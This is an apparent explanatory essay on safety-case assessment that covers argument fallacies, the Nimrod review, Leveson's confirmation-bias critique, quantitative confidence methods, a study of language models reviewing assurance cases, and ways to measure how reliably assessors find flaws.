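| Unrepresentative sample | The developer tested in July and claims a rate for the whole year |
| Fallacious composition | The camera, detector and brakes each passed their tests, so the shuttle is safe |
| Oversimplification | The detector passed in a simulator that nobody has compared with the campus |

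Arguing from ignorance is a fallacy only if nobody has looked properly. If reviewers had checked all the raw video against laser scanner data, the absence of recorded misses would be good evidence.

A computer could not have found these flaws by checking the logic alone. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon examined the 45 flaws from the three cases and concluded that none was strictly formal, meaning visible in the argument's structure regardless of what its words refer to. In his example, a logic program takes the premises that the Desert Bank, a fictional company, is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and "proves" that the company is next to a river. The shuttle's case would contain the same mistake if "encounter" meant a video frame in the test report and a whole meeting with a pedestrian in the top claim. Making every step deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, forces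 the developer to write down the doubtful premise, but a person still has to notice that it is doubtful.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. Engineers had added parts of the fuel and air-duct systems over the years, including the in-flight refuelling equipment.

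BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Ministry of Defence about a year and a half before the aircraft was lost. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review of the loss published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident. According to his review, BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports.

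Anyone who counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was incomplete, so subtle reasoning was not the main problem. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. The flight record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed during those years, as the shuttle's detector changes when its developer retrains it.

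Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. The Nimrod safety case proves that an accepted case can be badly wrong, but we don't know how often this happens because nobody has re-examined a representative sample of accepted cases.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

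In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have helped to develop the method, reply to its critics. They reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the safety case at the end of development. Researchers have insisted since the 1990s that it should grow along with the design. But Habli and his colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and they describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. The main review of that evidence relied on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic testing.

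They add that most other safety activities have the same weakness, so the useful comparison is between safety cases and the alternatives, such as detailed rules for each industry. This seems fair, but a safety case takes money and time that engineers could spend on other work, such as more testing, and nobody has shown which use prevents more accidents.

In another reply, from *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor argues that confirmation bias originally had a narrower meaning, in which people act on a belief, experience the world as if it were true, and then believe it more strongly. On this definition, a safety case that matches experience has served its purpose. But the Nimrod's 30 years of service fit the definition quite well, and the worry about selective evidence remains whatever the term means.

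Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, points to research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. He ran an experiment on whether the notation affects the structure of the arguments people write. Finding such an effect would be useful, but it would not show whether one notation makes flaws easier for an assessor to find. A counter-case addresses Leveson's objection more directly, but somebody would still have to test whether assessors who commission one find more flaws.

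### Calculating confidence through an argument

Some researchers want to replace part of the assessor's judgement with a calculation. The assessor gives a number for each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the numbers into a level of confidence in the top claim.

The most familiar tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims in which arrows show which claims depend on which. Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 95% sure that the developer ran the test properly and 80% sure that the test encounters resemble real ones. If these judgements are independent, there is a 76% chance that both are right. The assessor also has to say how likely the top claim is in each situation, perhaps 97% if both subclaims hold and 40% otherwise. The result is

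0.76 × 0.97 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.83

or 83% confidence. If the assessor had written 10% instead of 40%, the result would be 76%, and no data exist to settle which figure is better.

A single probability also hides how much the assessor knows. Someone might be 80% sure after a long investigation or after a guess. Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two by recording how far the evidence supports a claim (belief) and how far it leaves the claim possible (plausibility). Subjective logic expresses the same information as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For the shuttle, the opinions might be:

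| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test properly | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The test encounters resemble real ones | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.145 | 0.315 |

The belief that both claims are true is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The disbelief, that at least one is false, is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.145. The remaining 0.315 is uncertainty, and the plausibility is 1 − 0.145 = 0.855. The assessor can see that most of the doubt comes from missing evidence about resemblance, and that a better traffic survey might help. But the inputs are still opinions, and multiplying them again assumes that they are independent.

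### How these methods go wrong

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one took weighted averages. For nine of them, they found an example that produced an implausible answer. To keep the test fair, they adapted the inventors' own examples where they could and kept similar weights and rules. Of the other three methods, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test.

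One Dempster-Shafer method gave strange results for a system with 21 hazards. The top claim was that engineers had dealt with all of them, so a single untreated hazard would make it false. Yet when the evidence about one hazard turned strongly negative, the calculated support for the claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the support dropped to 0.08.

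In a Bayesian network from another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe from 90% to 86%. Under a third method, the score for checking a list of hazards depended on whether the people who checked it were independent, had attended the hazard workshops and had information about their competence on file. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could have earned the highest score, because that record would count as information about their competence.

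A method may work well in general and fail only in unusual cases, but it would take experiments to show this, and only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical support. For one of these two, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none of them had measured its accuracy.

The other was an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. However, the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. Agreement with the students also doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

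Practitioners seem to share these doubts. In interviews from 2024, 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases said they relied mostly on peer review, checklists and the search for defeaters. They preferred qualitative methods, partly because quantitative ones took extra work, lacked guidance and depended on subjective inputs, and partly because they were unsure what the results meant or whether to trust them. One exception is BlackBerry QNX, a supplier of safety-critical software. Its white paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company prepared the same argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, because external auditors expect one, and as a Bayesian network, to convince its own safety engineers.

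Researchers have since tried to design methods that avoid the published counterexamples. These methods may be better, but that is a low standard. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar results, and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents. Passing the first test is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always gives "medium" would pass it.

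None of this applies to probabilities inside a claim, such as "The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000." That probability describes the detector, and failure-free encounters can support it by a calculation with known assumptions. Problems arise when someone also estimates the probability that those assumptions hold and combines it with other such estimates.

### True, false or uncertain

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) has the assessor mark each bottom claim as true, false or uncertain, without using numbers for confidence. Marking a claim true or false requires strong knowledge, which means that the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method was sound. Someone must also have looked for contrary evidence. A claim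 with weaker support can still count as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true.

The marks then move up the argument. If the justification for a step is true, the upper claim takes the value of the claims beneath it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the upper claim becomes uncertain, however good the evidence below it.

They demonstrate this on a machine-learned tool that detects cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The evidence is that the tool and the experts found cracks equally well in the same test photographs. This supports the top claim only if experts do as well with photographs as they do on site. They might see more cracks on site, and nobody had resolved that doubt, so the top claim is uncertain. Comparing how well experts find cracks on site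 and at a screen might resolve it, but a higher score on the photographs would not.

The main drawback is that one small doubt has the same effect as ten large ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with open doubts, but the shuttle's case would then probably stay uncertain forever. They mention a way to turn their rule into probabilities:

P(claim) = P(evidence) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification))

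If the assessor is 95% sure of the evidence but only 20% sure that it is relevant, the formula gives 0.19 + 0.40 = 59%. Most of that is the 0.40, which comes from the value of 0.5 that the formula uses for complete ignorance. The researchers warn against using the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their own method on real cases, and two assessors using it could still disagree about whether knowledge is "strong".

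### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes, so it might make a cheap second reviewer. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, for a lane-keeping system, a part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server. Varying the instructions and repeating the runs produced 960 reviews, which one of the researchers scored from 1 (best) to 5.

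The models found some real flaws. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the pump's case offered no evidence for its claim about preventing overdoses. GPT-4.1 found every duplicate label in the same case. Overall, the models consistently found at least half of such duplicates.

The models also reported flaws that the argument did not have. Gemini reported that the claim about preventing underdoses had no support, although the case did support it. The model had apparently confused this claim with another that had the same label. Other reviews referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist, or objected to supporting documents only because the models had not received them. Some criticisms were too general to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 objected that certain test logs might be inadequate if they were not comprehensive, which is true of any test log.

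With step-by-step instructions and an example, the reviews scored better for how well their criticisms were explained (1.1 to 2.1, where lower is better) than for usefulness (1.9 to 3.9). A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a criticism is useful. Agreement between the models' judgements of the quality of the cases was also low, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

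The study had no complete list of the true flaws, so it could not measure what share of them the models found or how many of the models' objections were wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do considerably better. But there seems to be no test published in 2026 or earlier that compares models with human reviewers on cases with known flaws.

Such a test would also have to measure whether models and people miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 16% of the flaws, but if they miss the same ones, the model adds nothing. The same problem arose with the shuttle's detector and its radar guard. Some overlap is likely, because a model that reads only the safety case cannot discover a hazard that the safety case's writers left out. The assessor should at least finish their own list of flaws before reading the model's, or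 the two reviews will not be independent.

### Measuring an assessor

Planting flaws in a safety case would measure most directly how reliably an assessor finds them. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would review safety arguments with and without the list of fallacies. For the shuttle, someone outside the review team could prepare a copy of the case with 20 deliberate flaws. For example, they might replace the independent list of encounters with the detector's own log, or remove low sun from the list of conditions. If the assessor finds 14 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%.

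If an assessor finds about 70% of the flaws planted in a case and also reports seven genuine flaws, the case probably contains about ten genuine flaws, so about three remain unfound. This estimate works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. The test should therefore include omissions, which are probably harder to notice than false statements. It should also count unjustified objections, because an assessor who objects to everything will find every planted flaw.

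Double review needs less preparation. Two assessors read the real case separately and record their findings before discussing them. They agree in advance how to count repeated flaws, which would have prevented the confusion in Greenwell's study. If one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, they have found 14 different flaws out of an estimated 15. Assessors with different backgrounds, such as a statistician and a road-safety engineer, are less likely to miss the same flaws, so their overlap gives a better estimate of how many remain.

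Neither method shows whether the final verdict was right. To test that, assessors would have to make forecasts that later events can contradict. The shuttle's assessor might write down a 90% probability that the detector will miss at most one person next year. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

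One shuttle provides very little evidence. If the claimed rate is exactly right, the chance of at most one miss in a year is 91%, but a detector that is five times worse still has a 29% chance. With 20 similar systems, the scores become informative. Suppose an assessor gives 90% confidence each time and is wrong on five of them. The average score is 0.21, worse than the 0.19 from saying 75% every time. A well-calibrated assessor would have only about a 4% chance of being wrong at least that often, so the record would be fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

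Assessors can learn faster by forecasting events that happen more often. They could predict how many people the detector will be late to report in the first month, what share of encounters will be of a kind missing from the tests, or how well the detector will perform on a second campus. The judgement that matters most for a learned component is how far its test results will carry over to new conditions, and these forecasts test that judgement.

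If an assessor rejects a system, it normally never enters service, so scoring can't show whether the rejection was right. An assessor who rejects almost everything could therefore keep an excellent record. Running some of the rejected detectors in shadow mode would show how many of them met their claims.
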